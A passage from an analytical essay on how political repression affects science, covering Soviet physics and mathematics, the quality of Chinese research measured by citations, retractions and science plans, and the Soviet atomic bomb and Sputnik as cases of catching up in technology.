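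Physicists later used their standing to protect other people. Landau and several heads of the nuclear and space programmes signed the 1955 letter against Lysenko. In 1964 physicists and mathematicians in the Academy of Sciences organised a vote that kept one of Lysenko's associates out, and Khrushchev threatened to dissolve the academy. When his colleagues removed him three months later, their list of his mistakes included his tactless treatment of the academy and his support for Lysenko.

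### Nobel Prizes

Soviet scientists won eight Nobel Prizes in the natural sciences while the country existed. Josephson gives the same total in *Scientists, the Public and the Party Under Gorbachev*.

| Field | Laureates | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 7 | Cherenkov, Frank and Tamm (1958), Landau (1962), Basov and Prokhorov (1964), Kapitsa (1978) |
| Chemistry | 1 | Semenov (1956) |
| Physiology or medicine | 0 | |

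Three more physicists later won Nobel Prizes for work they did in the Soviet Union, Alferov in 2000 and Abrikosov and Ginzburg in 2003. Physics Today's count of eight physicists seems to include these three and leave out Tamm and Kapitsa, who finished university in 1918. Soviet mathematicians also won three Fields Medals, the best-known award in their subject, but the authorities did not let two of the winners travel abroad to collect their medals.

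Much of the prize-winning work was done when the terror was at its height or had recently ended. Cherenkov, Frank, Tamm, Kapitsa and Landau all made their discoveries between 1934 and 1941. Most of them had studied in the 1920s or earlier, so training from before the worst repression explains part of the early success, as it does in Germany. It does not explain the success of Basov or Abrikosov, who graduated after the war.

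### Graham's thesis and Kojevnikov's reply

In *What Have We Learned About Science and Technology from the Russian Experience?* (1998), the American historian Loren Graham argues from this record that science is much more robust than Western scholars had believed and depends less directly on political freedom. In a passage that MIT Technology Review quotes, he says that the Soviet Union repressed science atrociously but also funded it more generously, relative to its resources, than any other country in history. He concludes that, for scientific results, "the support counted for more than the repression."

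The 1990s gave Graham's view some support. Russian scientists could travel, publish and speak freely, but the money ran out. Institutes stopped paying salaries for months at a time, according to doc.surf's *science and technology in the soviet union*. In 2002, Graham's *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* described widespread fears that Russian science would die. It had done better under the Soviet system, when it had money but little freedom. The comparison is rough, though, because the whole economy collapsed in the 1990s and many of the best scientists left as soon as they could.

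Genetics shows that state funding did not guarantee good science. The government also funded Lysenko's institutes, and more money for a false theory would only have produced more false results. Soviet physics was strong, but we cannot tell from that how much stronger it would have been if the police had left physicists alone.

The historian Alexei Kojevnikov agrees with Graham that Soviet science is an excellent test case, and he does not dispute the claim about funding. His objection is to the standard people use. Scholars still judge Soviet science against an ideal of pure, apolitical research, he argues, although they have stopped believing that democracies live up to it. He prefers to describe a series of bargains between politicians and scientists, two privileged groups who needed each other:

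- In the 1920s, experts who opposed communism could hold senior government posts if they kept their politics private.
- From 1928 to 1931 the party broke this bargain. Activists hounded the older experts, and colleges rushed young communists through technical training in two or three years. The new engineers were so poorly qualified that Stalin called off the campaign.
- From 1932 academics regained their titles, standards and privileges, and had to declare their loyalty in public.
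- After Stalin's death, scientists gained considerable autonomy inside their institutes as long as they left politics to the party.

Kojevnikov argues that the party granted money and some freedom together, to the people it needed. If he is right, Graham cannot neatly weigh support against repression. Kojevnikov's *Stalin's Great Science* (2004) adds that physicists could argue freely about physics because they kept it apart from more dangerous subjects. A national score for academic freedom would not show this, because it would be the same for physicists and historians.

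The party's bargains with scientists were very unreliable in Stalin's time. Landau had broken the terms by writing a political leaflet, but the party also punished Vavilov, who had served the state loyally and even helped Lysenko's early career. Scientists had no court or newspaper to turn to when the party broke its side of the bargain.

### Results per scientist

Critics of the Soviet system point out that its science produced poor results for its size. The country had a scientific workforce of 1.5 million in 1991, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Russia's Science Crisis*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Innovation behind the Iron Curtain* reported that the Soviet Union had for decades spent a larger share of its national income on research than the United States, yet American researchers generally won more prizes, made more breakthroughs and turned more ideas into products. Between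 1956 and 1991, Americans won about 40 Nobel Prizes in physics to the Soviet Union's seven. Josephson adds that Western scholars cited Soviet colleagues less often than the number of Soviet journals would suggest.

The objection is sound, but repression is only one possible reason for the gap. According to The Wilson Quarterly, as much as 80% of the Soviet research budget went to military projects, and secret work receives few citations or prizes. Scientists also lacked laboratory equipment and computers, perhaps their greatest handicap according to The Scientist's *Physics Stands Out As Foremost Field In Soviet Science*. Poverty and central planning can cause such shortages even without terror.

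Mathematics allows a fairer comparison because it needs little equipment. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compiled the records of 12,224 Soviet and 29,392 American mathematicians. Their averages imply that between 1978 and 1991 Soviet mathematicians published about 8.7 papers each and Americans about 6.7. But a Soviet paper received less than a third as many citations as an American one.

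Some of that gap reflects ignorance of Soviet work. After 1990 the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even for papers published before 1990, the share was 40% higher than the earlier trend predicted. Ignorance probably does not explain the whole gap, because the comparison counts only citations from 2000 onwards, when mathematicians in both countries had been in regular contact for a decade.

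### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union was a better test of Soviet science than citations, because foreign universities had to decide whether to hire its scientists. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

Soviet mathematicians worked in a very isolated community. In 1936 the party press attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin for, among other things, publishing his best results abroad, and his Soviet colleagues then began to publish almost exclusively at home and in Russian. Officials opened their foreign letters. Soviet and American mathematicians increasingly worked in different fields. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but for every American paper, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics.

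Americans quickly began learning from Soviet research. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor could help because his colleagues at home had worked extensively on such problems.

To measure the effect on American mathematicians, Borjas and Doran gave each one an overlap score, the correlation between that person's mix of fields and the Soviet mix before 1990. A score of 1 means the same mix, and 0 means no relation. They then estimated an equation of this form:

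papers per year = personal constant + year constant + effect of experience + θ × overlap (from 1992 onwards)

θ should be positive if Soviet ideas mainly helped Americans in the same fields, and negative if competition mattered more. The estimate was −0.133. Over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008, an American with complete overlap would have published about 2.2 fewer papers than one with none. That is about a third of the average American's output of 6.8 papers. Few people overlapped completely, so the typical loss was smaller.

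The quarter of Americans whose work was most like the Soviets' also wrote roughly 15 to 20% fewer highly cited papers after 1992. Many moved to lower-ranked universities, and younger ones were much more likely to stop publishing. Those who wrote papers with an émigré had no drop in highly cited papers, although they may have differed from the others to begin with.

The total output of American mathematics did not clearly grow, because the émigrés' papers roughly replaced the ones that Americans no longer wrote. By contrast, the arrival of German Jewish chemists raised American patenting in their fields by 31%. Borjas and Doran think a shortage of jobs and attention limited growth in mathematics. Mathematics departments that trained doctoral students had 6,008 full-time staff in 1990–91 and only 6,147 four years later, so most of the Soviets took posts that Americans would otherwise have held.

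The American losses are evidence of the quality of Soviet science. Universities with a free choice preferred these émigrés to local candidates, and editors gave them journal space. Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré in the United States published 27 papers. Comparing that figure with the American average favors the émigrés, because Borjas and Doran could identify émigrés only if they had published after 1992, while their American sample includes people who had stopped publishing. The émigrés were also under 3% of Soviet mathematicians and far more productive than those who stayed. The study therefore shows that the best Soviet mathematicians were excellent by world standards, but not that the average one was.

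Soviet mathematics also qualifies the First World War evidence that isolation damages research. A community of 12,000 mathematicians was large enough to sustain its own schools, such as the one that Andrey Kolmogorov built in Moscow from the 1930s. The isolation was also never complete, since Soviet scientists could follow foreign work in journals, as Holloway notes. But mathematicians may have done best when the controls were loosest. Borjas and Doran quote Boris Polyak, who worked in the Soviet Union and remembered 1955 to 1970 as both the least oppressive period and a "golden age". He blamed secrecy and other restrictions for the decline that followed. This is only one man's recollection, but it suggests that repression harmed even the strongest fields.

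### Which fields did well

A field seems to have been protected if it needed little equipment, if it was far from ideology and public policy, or if the armed forces wanted it. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Field | Equipment needed | Political sensitivity | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very little | Low | Moderate | World class |
| Theoretical physics | Very little | Moderate | Very high after 1945 | World class |
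| Statistics | Little | High | Moderate | Very weak |
| Genetics | Moderate | Very high | Low | Suppressed for 16 years |
| Laboratory sciences that relied on computers | A great deal | Usually low | Varied | Held back by shortages |

Soviet mathematicians were weak in statistics, although it costs no more than the rest of mathematics. Lawrence Shepp, an American mathematician who knew Soviet colleagues from the 1960s, told Borjas and Doran that they avoided it because it meant handling politically sensitive data. Chance also mattered. Soviet mathematicians were weak in algebraic geometry too, which has no political content, apparently because nobody had founded a strong school in the field.

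Military value could protect a politically sensitive field, as it did quantum mechanics, but this protection came too late for the physicists whom the police shot in the 1930s. It also depended on scientists convincing the leadership that an attack on their theories would delay a weapon. Geneticists could not make that argument. At the 1948 session they warned that banning genetics would damage agriculture, but Stalin had already sided with Lysenko.

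The quality of Soviet science also depended on who ran each field. Graham says in *Science in the New Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the Soviet system worked poorly where second-rate scientists were in charge, as in biology for much of the Soviet period. Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chinese social science departments, where quality fell under weaker leaders and rose under stronger ones. Soviet physics had strong leaders in Kapitsa and Kurchatov, as did mathematics in Kolmogorov. In biology, the party gave the same kind of power to Lysenko, and his critics could not remove him until the party stopped supporting him.

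## The quality of Chinese science today

China is the largest current test of whether repressive governments damage their own science. It ranks in the bottom tenth of countries for academic freedom, and the Communist Party has governed it since 1949, so almost all its working scientists went to school under one-party rule. They publish more papers than the scientists of any other country, and most of the argument is about how good those papers are.

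### Output in leading journals

The Nature Index, a database run by the publisher Springer Nature, counts papers in 177 journals and one conference, and credits each country with a fraction of each paper according to its share of the authors. According to Nature Index (2026), China's output rose 22.4% between 2024 and 2025, and American output rose 4.2%. China led in five of the seven subject areas, and the United States led in the other two, health sciences and social sciences. Nine of the ten institutions with the most output were Chinese, and the other was Harvard, which ranked third.

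China took the lead only recently. The Quincy Institute's *China's Historic Rise to the Top of the Scientific Ladder* uses the index's older list of 145 journals, in which the United States led China by 29,172 papers to 19,097 in 2020. By 2024 China led by 37,273 to 31,930 and published 2.5 times as much chemistry research as the United States.

*The Geography of Science* (Nagaraj and Yao, 2026) covers 44 million papers published between 1980 and 2022. Over that period, China's share of all papers rose from almost nothing to 32%, while the American share fell from 40% to 15%. The paper puts China's share of papers in top journals at over 35%. NBER's summary, *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026), also gives over 35% in its text but 32% in its headline finding, which is probably the share of all papers given by mistake. The summary's chart of the top 5% of journals puts China at about 28%.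 All three top-journal figures are higher than the American share, which is about 24%.

Scientists in China made up 26% of the researchers who published in top journals in 2022. If they wrote 28% of the papers, they were about as productive as average, and if they wrote 35%, they were considerably more productive than their colleagues abroad. Either result counts against the view that repression makes individual scientists much less productive. However, the comparison leaves out scientists who never publish in such journals, and Chinese universities give their staff strong reasons to publish a lot.

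### Home bias in citations

*China's SCI-indexed publications* (2020) reports that Chinese papers from 2009 to 2019 received an average of 10.92 citations, below the world average of 12.68, which ranked China 16th among the 22 largest producers of papers. China improved faster at producing highly cited papers. In 2010 it had a fifth as many papers as the United States in the most cited 1%, according to *The Globalization of Science* (2024), but by 2020 it had about 11,000 and the United States had about 8,000.

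Many of these citations come from other Chinese scientists. To find out how many are more than one would expect, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, studied 3.75 million articles that 461 leading journals published between 2000 and 2021. They assumed that without any bias, a country would supply the same share of the citations to its own papers as it supplies of the world's papers:

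home bias = (citations from home / all citations received) − (country's papers / world's papers)

Suppose a country publishes 20% of the world's papers, and 500 of the 1,000 citations to its papers come from within the country. Without home bias, only 20% of the citations, or 200, would be domestic, so its home bias is 50% − 20%, or 30 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues correct for this by counting all 500 foreign citations but only 200 of the domestic ones, for a total of 700. The table applies the same steps to China and the United States. Its shares of world papers and corrected totals are calculated from Qiu and colleagues' other figures.

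| | Invented country | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that come from home | 50% | 57.2% | 37.1% |
| Share of the world's papers | 20% | 14.9% | 21.2% |
| Home bias, in percentage points | 30 | 42.3 | 15.9 |
| Citations received | 1,000 | 16.9 million | 81 million |
| Citations after correction | 700 | 9.8 million | 68 million |

Correcting for home bias moves China from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. China has the largest home bias of any major country, well ahead of Iran and India, which each score 23.2 points. It also has the largest bias in 18 of 20 fields. Distance and language do not explain China's home bias.

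Defenders of Chinese science reply that a large, strong research community will naturally cite itself. The formula adjusts for size but not fully for specialisation, because its 20 fields are too broad. If half the world's battery chemists worked in China, a good paper on batteries would collect many Chinese citations without favouritism. But Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. Some Chinese authors may therefore be citing people who can help their careers, such as the senior scientists who review their grant applications.

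Low foreign citation counts can also mean that foreigners have overlooked good work, as Americans did with Soviet mathematics before 1990. Every country in the study favours its own papers to some extent. The correction removes China's extra home citations but does not restore the foreign citations China loses because Americans and Germans favour their own countries' papers.

A more serious problem is that the ranking adds up citations over 22 years, during which China's share of articles in these journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8%. Most Chinese papers are therefore recent and have had few years to collect citations, while many American ones have had twenty. This also affects the averages per paper, which are 71.4 citations for the United States and 39.7 for China, or 23.0 after the correction. The expected share of home citations is also out of date, because it is based on China's long-run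 average share of world papers. Using its 2019 share, 27.5%, would put China's home bias at about 30 points, which would still be the largest. Fourth place thus describes the average of the past two decades better than it describes Chinese science now.

### Selective journals and influence abroad

The Nature Index avoids home bias because it doesn't use citations. Nature Index chose the journals it added in 2026 after asking more than 4,000 researchers where they would publish their most significant work. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours scientific cooperation with China, argues that success in the index shows real quality because reviewers from many countries judge the papers and the journals often reject more than 90% of submissions.

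That is a good answer to the claim that China produces only quantity. But the Quincy Institute goes too far in calling these papers breakthroughs. The index covered about 125,000 articles in 2025, and most of them must be competent additions to what scientists already knew. Editors also accept a paper before anyone has tried to build on it.

Scientists outside China do seem to have built on Chinese work. Ku and Mu (2025), in *The Rise of China and the Global Production of Scientific Knowledge*, measured how exposed each university department outside mainland China was to the growth of Chinese research:

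exposure = sum over topics of (topic's share of the department's papers in 1990–95 × growth of Chinese research on the topic from 1995 to 2020)

A chemistry department that already worked on topics in which China later expanded would have a high exposure score, even if it never dealt with anyone in China. Ku and Mu compared departments in the same field and found that one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 27% faster growth in highly cited papers in chemistry and 36% faster growth in engineering and materials science. In clinical and life sciences, it was associated with 8% slower growth.

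Ku and Mu found the same pattern when they counted papers in a fixed list of good journals, and when they left out papers with Chinese co-authors or funding. This suggests that the pattern doesn't come only from having more Chinese scientists to cite the foreign papers. The exposed departments also cited Chinese research more in most fields. China may have expanded in topics that were about to become important anyway, which would make its influence look larger than it was. Even so, the results would be surprising if most Chinese chemistry papers were worthless.

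Ku and Mu also measured novelty by counting two-word phrases in titles that nobody in the field had used in the previous ten years. Exposed departments produced more new phrases in chemistry and engineering and fewer in the life sciences. These results are evidence about how Chinese research affects foreigners, and only indirectly about how original Chinese scientists are.

According to the NBER summary, Chinese institutions produce over 60% of breakthrough papers in materials engineering, communications engineering and physical chemistry. Home bias may inflate this figure, because researchers usually identify breakthroughs by their citations, and between 58% and 68% of the citations to Chinese papers come from China, even for breakthroughs. Nobel Prizes come too late to show how good Chinese science is today. Tu Youyou, the first Chinese scientist working in China to win one in the natural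 sciences, won in 2015 for malaria research from the 1970s.

### Strong and weak fields

China is strongest in chemistry, materials and engineering. It is much weaker in medicine and social science, and the gap is largest in the most selective journals. In *The rise of China in academic research*, a European Central Bank working paper, Cozariuc, Laeven and Popov counted the articles in 40 long-established journals, such as *Cell* and *The Lancet*.

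| Field | China, 2000–2005 | China, 2017–2022 | United States, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.4% | 36.4% | 20.8% |
| Physics | 2.1% | 23.5% | 24.2% |
| Biology | 0.8% | 11.9% | 42.3% |
| Mathematics | 1.2% | 5.3% | 48.8% |
| Medicine | 0.3% | 4.4% | 47.0% |
| Economics | 0.2% | 1.8% | 63.9% |

The physics figure probably flatters China, since three of the four journals behind it mainly publish materials science.

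Political sensitivity could explain the result for economics, but not the rest of the table. Medicine is rarely more sensitive than chemistry. Mathematics is about as politically safe as a subject can be, and it was one of the Soviet Union's best fields, yet China has only 5.3% of the papers in these mathematics journals. Chinese mathematics looks stronger when measured by citations, and Ku and Mu count it among the country's strong fields. The difference could mean that Chinese mathematicians cite each other generously, or that they mostly do applied work that the nine journals in this sample seldom publish.

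American medical research has other advantages. The Quincy Institute cites decades of funding from the National Institutes of Health and partnerships with drug companies. Most leading economics journals are American, and many of their articles use American data, which would put Chinese economists at a disadvantage even if China were free.

The pattern fits the finding that autocracies excel in a narrower set of fields than democracies. The United States and Germany are among the top five countries in all seven subject areas of the Nature Index. But the fields China leads are close to manufacturing, so this narrowness may not hold back its technology much. In computer science, China's share of articles in the top journals that Qiu and colleagues studied rose from 2.4% in 2000 to 42.5% in 2021.

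### Retractions and paper mills

Journals retract papers that they find unreliable because of serious errors or fraud. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions issued since 1997 and found that authors in China had the largest share at all ten publishers. Chemistry World's *More than half of all retracted papers are from China, analysis finds* reports that China accounted for more than 52% of the retractions but 16.5% of research output. More than 91% of the retracted Chinese papers listed no foreign collaborators.

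Retractions are still rare, at 0.3% of the papers that China published between 2014 and 2024, though that is three times the world average, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine. The true rate of fraud is certainly higher, because a fake paper is retracted only if someone notices it and the publisher acts. Hindawi retracted 320 of every 10,000 papers, while Elsevier retracted about four. Hindawi issued a quarter of the retractions that Oppenlaender analysed.

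Many of the fakes come from paper mills, companies that write papers or invent data and sell them to researchers who need publications. The Chinese government now names some of the buyers. ScienceNet's *Serious academic fraud!* (2026) reproduces the sixth batch of paper-mill cases, 12 in all, which the National Health Commission published in November 2026. In one case, a researcher at a hospital in Tianjin had forged data about heart damage in rats and paid a paper mill to submit the article. The hospital barred the researcher from publicly funded projects for ten years and from promotion for five. The punishment came five years after the article was published in 2021. The fifth batch, published in July in Xinhua's *Results of fifth batch of paper-mill fraud cases announced* (2026), also involved mainly hospital staff and led to similar bans.

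The science ministry is trying to make such checks routine. *Science ministry leads campaign on papers retracted for misconduct* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the ministry keeps a database of serious offenders, which officials consult before they award grants and prizes or elect members of the national academies. The ministry is also testing new ways of evaluating researchers at 123 universities and institutes. Changing how researchers are evaluated is more promising, because hospitals that promote doctors for publishing will keep giving them a reason to buy from paper mills, however severely they punish those they catch.

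Fraud probably does more harm to the average quality of Chinese science than to its best work. It seems especially common in medicine, where China is already weak. Oppenlaender cites a study that found a large increase in suspicious cancer papers, many of them by Chinese authors. Politics contributes, because the government's influence over universities and hospitals made paper counts so important to careers. But many democracies also have a publish-or-perish culture, so China's higher rate of fraud is poor evidence of how repression affects research.

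### The 2006 science plan

In January 2006 the government adopted a National Medium- and Long-Term Plan for science and technology to make China a scientific superpower by 2050. The plan listed 68 priority topics, 16 major projects, 27 advanced technologies and 18 basic scientific questions. Research spending almost doubled by 2010 and reached about $378 billion in 2020, or 2.4% of national income.

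Cozariuc and colleagues tested whether the plan worked by comparing the fields it favoured (physics, chemistry, biology and medicine) with mathematics and economics, which it mostly left out:

effect = (growth in China's favoured fields − growth in its other fields) − (the same difference in other countries)

This comparison removes the effects of anything that helped all Chinese research equally, such as economic growth, and anything that helped a field everywhere, such as new laboratory methods. Before 2006, the favoured fields were not pulling ahead. Afterwards, by the paper's estimate, they produced 26% more articles per head than they otherwise would have, and the gap widened to 85% by 2022. Citations rose even more.

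These percentages are hard to interpret. Cozariuc and colleagues added 1 to the number of articles per million people before taking logarithms, because some countries published none. A country that goes from 0.1 articles per million people to 0.3 has tripled its output, but adding 1 turns those figures into 1.1 and 1.3, a rise of only 18%. China started far below one article per million, so the method greatly understates its growth. It also makes growth look smallest in fields whose journals publish few articles, such as mathematics and economics. The shares in the table above avoid this problem and still show more growth in the four favoured fields. Between the first period and the last, China's share grew 11- to 15-fold in those fields, about 8-fold in economics and about 5-fold in mathematics.

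The comparison fields are also imperfect. The plan did mention applications of mathematics, and economists may have fallen behind because their subject is politically sensitive. The gap widened over 16 years in which the government introduced many other policies. The plan also can't explain why China did so much better in chemistry than in medicine, since it favoured both.

China's record nevertheless counts against Polanyi's prediction that central direction would bring science almost to a standstill. Polanyi could have replied that China was catching up and could learn from American journals which problems mattered. That reply would have been reasonable in 2006, but it is less convincing for fields in which Chinese scientists now publish most of the leading work. He could also have replied that the plan's basic questions include headings as broad as "the structure of condensed matter",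 which leave physicists free to choose almost any problem. This resembles the kind of planning Bernal supported.

### Returning scientists and foreign partners

Many of China's best scientists trained abroad, and the government has recruited them since the 1990s, most famously through the Thousand Talents programme of 2008. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a study of more than 600,000 papers in very selective journals. The study identified 31 scientists who moved back to China in 2004 and 1,409 who did so in 2022. In total, it identified nearly 10,000 returning scientists, more than half of them from the United States.

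Local scientists who wrote a paper with a returnee scored about 8% higher on a citation-based measure of quality that year, and about 15% higher three years later. The comparison covers people who already had co-authors abroad, so the usual benefit of working with foreigners does not fully explain the gain. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was also associated with a 17% gain among colleagues who had never worked with a returnee. That estimate is less reliable because returnees may choose institutions that are already improving.

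The benefits again depended on the field. Returning chemists did better than similar scientists who stayed in the United States, but returning life scientists did worse. The government had money and recruits for both groups, so Chinese life science must lack something else. It may lack good hospitals for clinical research or a promotion system that discourages fraud, but the study did not test any explanation.

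Most Chinese scientists who train in the United States still don't return. About 83% of those with recent American doctorates in science and engineering remained there five years later, down from over 90% in the early 2000s. In 2016 about 17% of papers from outside China had at least one author with a Chinese name, according to *Bigger Than You Thought*. Scientists stay abroad partly for higher pay and better laboratories, so the share who stay doesn't measure how much they dislike China's political system. China has still reached its present position in science without most of the scientists who trained in the United States.

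Foreign collaboration seems to have mattered more for China's early rise than it does now. From 2018 the American government investigated many scientists with links to China, and joint work declined. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) shows that papers with both Chinese and American authors fell from 4.2% of the world's materials science papers in 2018 to 3.0% in 2021, and from 2.5% to 1.8% in chemistry. China's output in both fields kept growing. Nagaraj and Yao found a similar rise when they excluded papers written with researchers in other regions. However, China also gets foreign help through students and returnees who learned their methods abroad.

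### Political control of natural scientists

Chinese natural scientists receive a lot of political direction, but officials seldom tell them what results to find. The government decides which areas get money. Zhou reports that in September 2026 the science minister listed chips, machine tools and scientific instruments as priorities for the next five years, along with AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. Department heads and party secretaries at universities also put pressure on scientists.

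No official doctrine in Chinese physics or chemistry today resembles Lysenko's. Chinese universities have seldom removed natural scientists over politics. That record may understate the pressure, because people who expect punishment keep quiet, but a chemist can usually do excellent work without saying anything about the government. Problems arise when a result could embarrass officials. In 2020, for example, Chinese universities told researchers that papers on the origin of Covid-19 needed government approval before publication.

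Past repression also helped the natural sciences in one respect. According to Cozariuc and colleagues, after the student protests of 1989 the government turned away from liberal ideas and favoured science and engineering at the expense of the humanities and social sciences. Today more than 60% of China's new postgraduates have degrees in science, engineering, agriculture or medicine, which may be a result of that policy.

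Control has tightened since Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012, and China's academic freedom score has fallen. Xi made science central to the country's development strategy, created new funding bodies and tried to reduce dependence on Western technology. More recently, China's journal ranking system has begun to give less weight to international citation measures and more to national priorities. This could reduce the pressure to chase citations, but could also make it harder for Chinese scientists to find out from foreign reviewers when their work is poor.

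So far, tighter control has not visibly slowed China's natural sciences. China overtook the United States in the Nature Index while its academic freedom score was near its lowest. But many senior Chinese scientists began their careers before 2012 or trained abroad. In Germany, the students of purged departments suffered more than established professors. If tighter control is harming the training of Chinese scientists, the damage may not appear in these figures until the 2030s.

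## Whether frontier technology needs free science at home

Tighter political control may weaken Chinese science in the 2030s, but this will hold back Chinese technology only if that technology depends on Chinese science. This dependence is the argument's second premise.

### Discovering, building first and building second

Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union built its own in 1949. These three achievements require different things from a country's science.

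Discovering a new principle is the most demanding step, and Polanyi's case for letting scientists choose their own problems is strongest here. But a country can use a principle discovered elsewhere. The Berlin chemists who discovered fission published their results, and physicists in several countries were soon working on chain reactions.

Being first to turn a scientific principle into a working machine takes scientists who can extend published work, engineers who can design and build the machine, and a funder willing to pay before anyone knows whether it will work. The cost can be enormous, and a government or company that waits can let others take the risk.

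Building a technology second is much easier than building it first, and the builder may even be able to buy a working example. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) describe in *Rents and Economic Development* how Samsung, then a little-known South Korean company, bought an American microwave oven in 1976 and had an engineer take it apart. The first two copies melted. Samsung sold its first oven in 1979 and was the world's largest producer by 1987. South Korea was a dictatorship for nearly all of that time.

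As the melted ovens suggest, even copying takes some expertise. Economists call the ability to understand and use outside research absorptive capacity, and a country usually gets it by doing some research of its own. A more modest version of the second premise is therefore that a country needs competent scientists in the right fields but can leave the great discoveries to others.

### The case for the premise

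Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of prosperity distinguishes inclusive institutions, which give many people opportunities and incentives, from extractive ones, which serve a few. The theory implies that a country that wants inventions has to let people of all kinds try to invent, because people of all kinds have the talent for it. In nineteenth-century America, anyone who paid the fee could apply for a patent, and the leading inventors came from very varied backgrounds.

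A dictatorship can open up its economy without sharing political power, as China has done since 1978. Acemoglu and Robinson expect growth of this kind to run out, as it did in the Soviet Union, because unchecked rulers end up exploiting their power at the economy's expense. Their book *Why Nations Fail* (2012) adds another reason: rulers who fear for their position may block inventions, which ruin established businesses and create new centres of wealth. Emperor Francis I of Austria, for example, opposed railways because he thought they might bring revolution.

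Their theory does not include a timetable for when a dictatorship's growth will end. By their own dating, Soviet growth lasted from the late 1920s to the 1970s, and in that period the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb and launched the first satellite. Even if the theory is correct, a dictatorship could reach the frontier in several technologies before its growth ends.

The Oxford economist Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that centralised bureaucracies are good at catching up, because planners can see what richer countries have built and direct money towards it. At the frontier nobody knows which approach will work, so he thinks a country does better if many independent firms each try their own. He adds that planners have no benchmark there, so they cannot tell whether a factory is struggling because its staff aren't trying or because its problem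 is hard.

Frey's main example is Zelenograd, the Soviet answer to Silicon Valley, which Nikita Khrushchev founded on the edge of Moscow. Engineers in California moved between start-ups that were running many experiments at once, while government officials directed everything in Zelenograd. Frey says that the Soviet Union had enough scientific talent but that its institutions left little room for exploration.

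That explanation does not depend on repression, and some of Frey's other examples are democracies. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research spending went to improving production processes. Japan then missed the shift from hardware to software, which Frey blames on large business groups that kept new companies out. French planners and Italian state firms also struggled once computers made technology less predictable. If Frey is right, a dictatorship with competitive markets might do better at the frontier than a democracy dominated by a few protected companies.

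### The Soviet atomic bomb

Espionage probably got the Soviet Union its atomic bomb two or three years sooner. The country tested its first bomb in August 1949. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about a book by the historian David Holloway, reports that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American bomb.

Soviet physicists had started on their own. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway describes how, between 1939 and 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. They calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material. Their calculation built on a paper Rudolf Peierls had published in a British journal, the same paper that Peierls and Otto Frisch used as the basis for their memorandum.

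The German invasion of June 1941 interrupted this work. That autumn a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report that said a bomb was feasible, but Moscow did nothing with it for about a year. The army was fighting to save the capital. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected a trap, and his suspicion kept the project from getting the full benefit of its excellent spies. According to a KGB officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly, Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work with no future.

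The most useful information came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to experiment with, so they did not know that its atoms often split spontaneously, which rules out the simplest kind of bomb. Fuchs told them about the problem and described the American solution, a shell of explosives that squeezes the plutonium. Khariton later told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, copied this design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

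Espionage could not supply the material for a bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Soviet government did not know in August 1945 where it would find enough uranium. A team including Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Mines in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, then supplied most of the early uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

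Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947. The first Soviet test came four years after Stalin made the project his top priority, whereas the Americans, with no design to copy, had needed about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union was much poorer and had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, which explains part of the difference. Even so, the stolen design saved only a few years, because producing the plutonium took most of the time.

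Holloway argues that the secrets were useful only because Soviet physics was already strong. Soviet scientists later developed a hydrogen bomb independently. This supports the modest form of the premise, since a country without good physicists could not have done what Kurchatov's team did. But these physicists were not free. Beria placed a representative in every nuclear plant, and people sent the authorities letters denouncing Khariton. Scientists later told a story, probably untrue, that Beria had listed how each of them would be punished if the first test failed, and used the same list to award medals when it succeeded.

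The Soviet bomb owed something to free science in Britain, where some of the physicists involved had trained with more freedom than they had at home. Khariton took his doctorate at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford in the 1920s, and Pyotr Kapitsa, who sat on the committee that oversaw the project, had spent about twelve years there.

### Sputnik

The Soviet government concentrated its resources on a missile, and the first satellite was an addition to that project. The satellite is nevertheless usually taken as proof that a dictatorship can win a race by concentrating its resources. Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* describes how the engineer Sergei Korolev received orders in May 1954 to develop the R-7, a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Six days later, Korolev wrote to the government to propose a satellite as well, since the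 same rocket could launch one.

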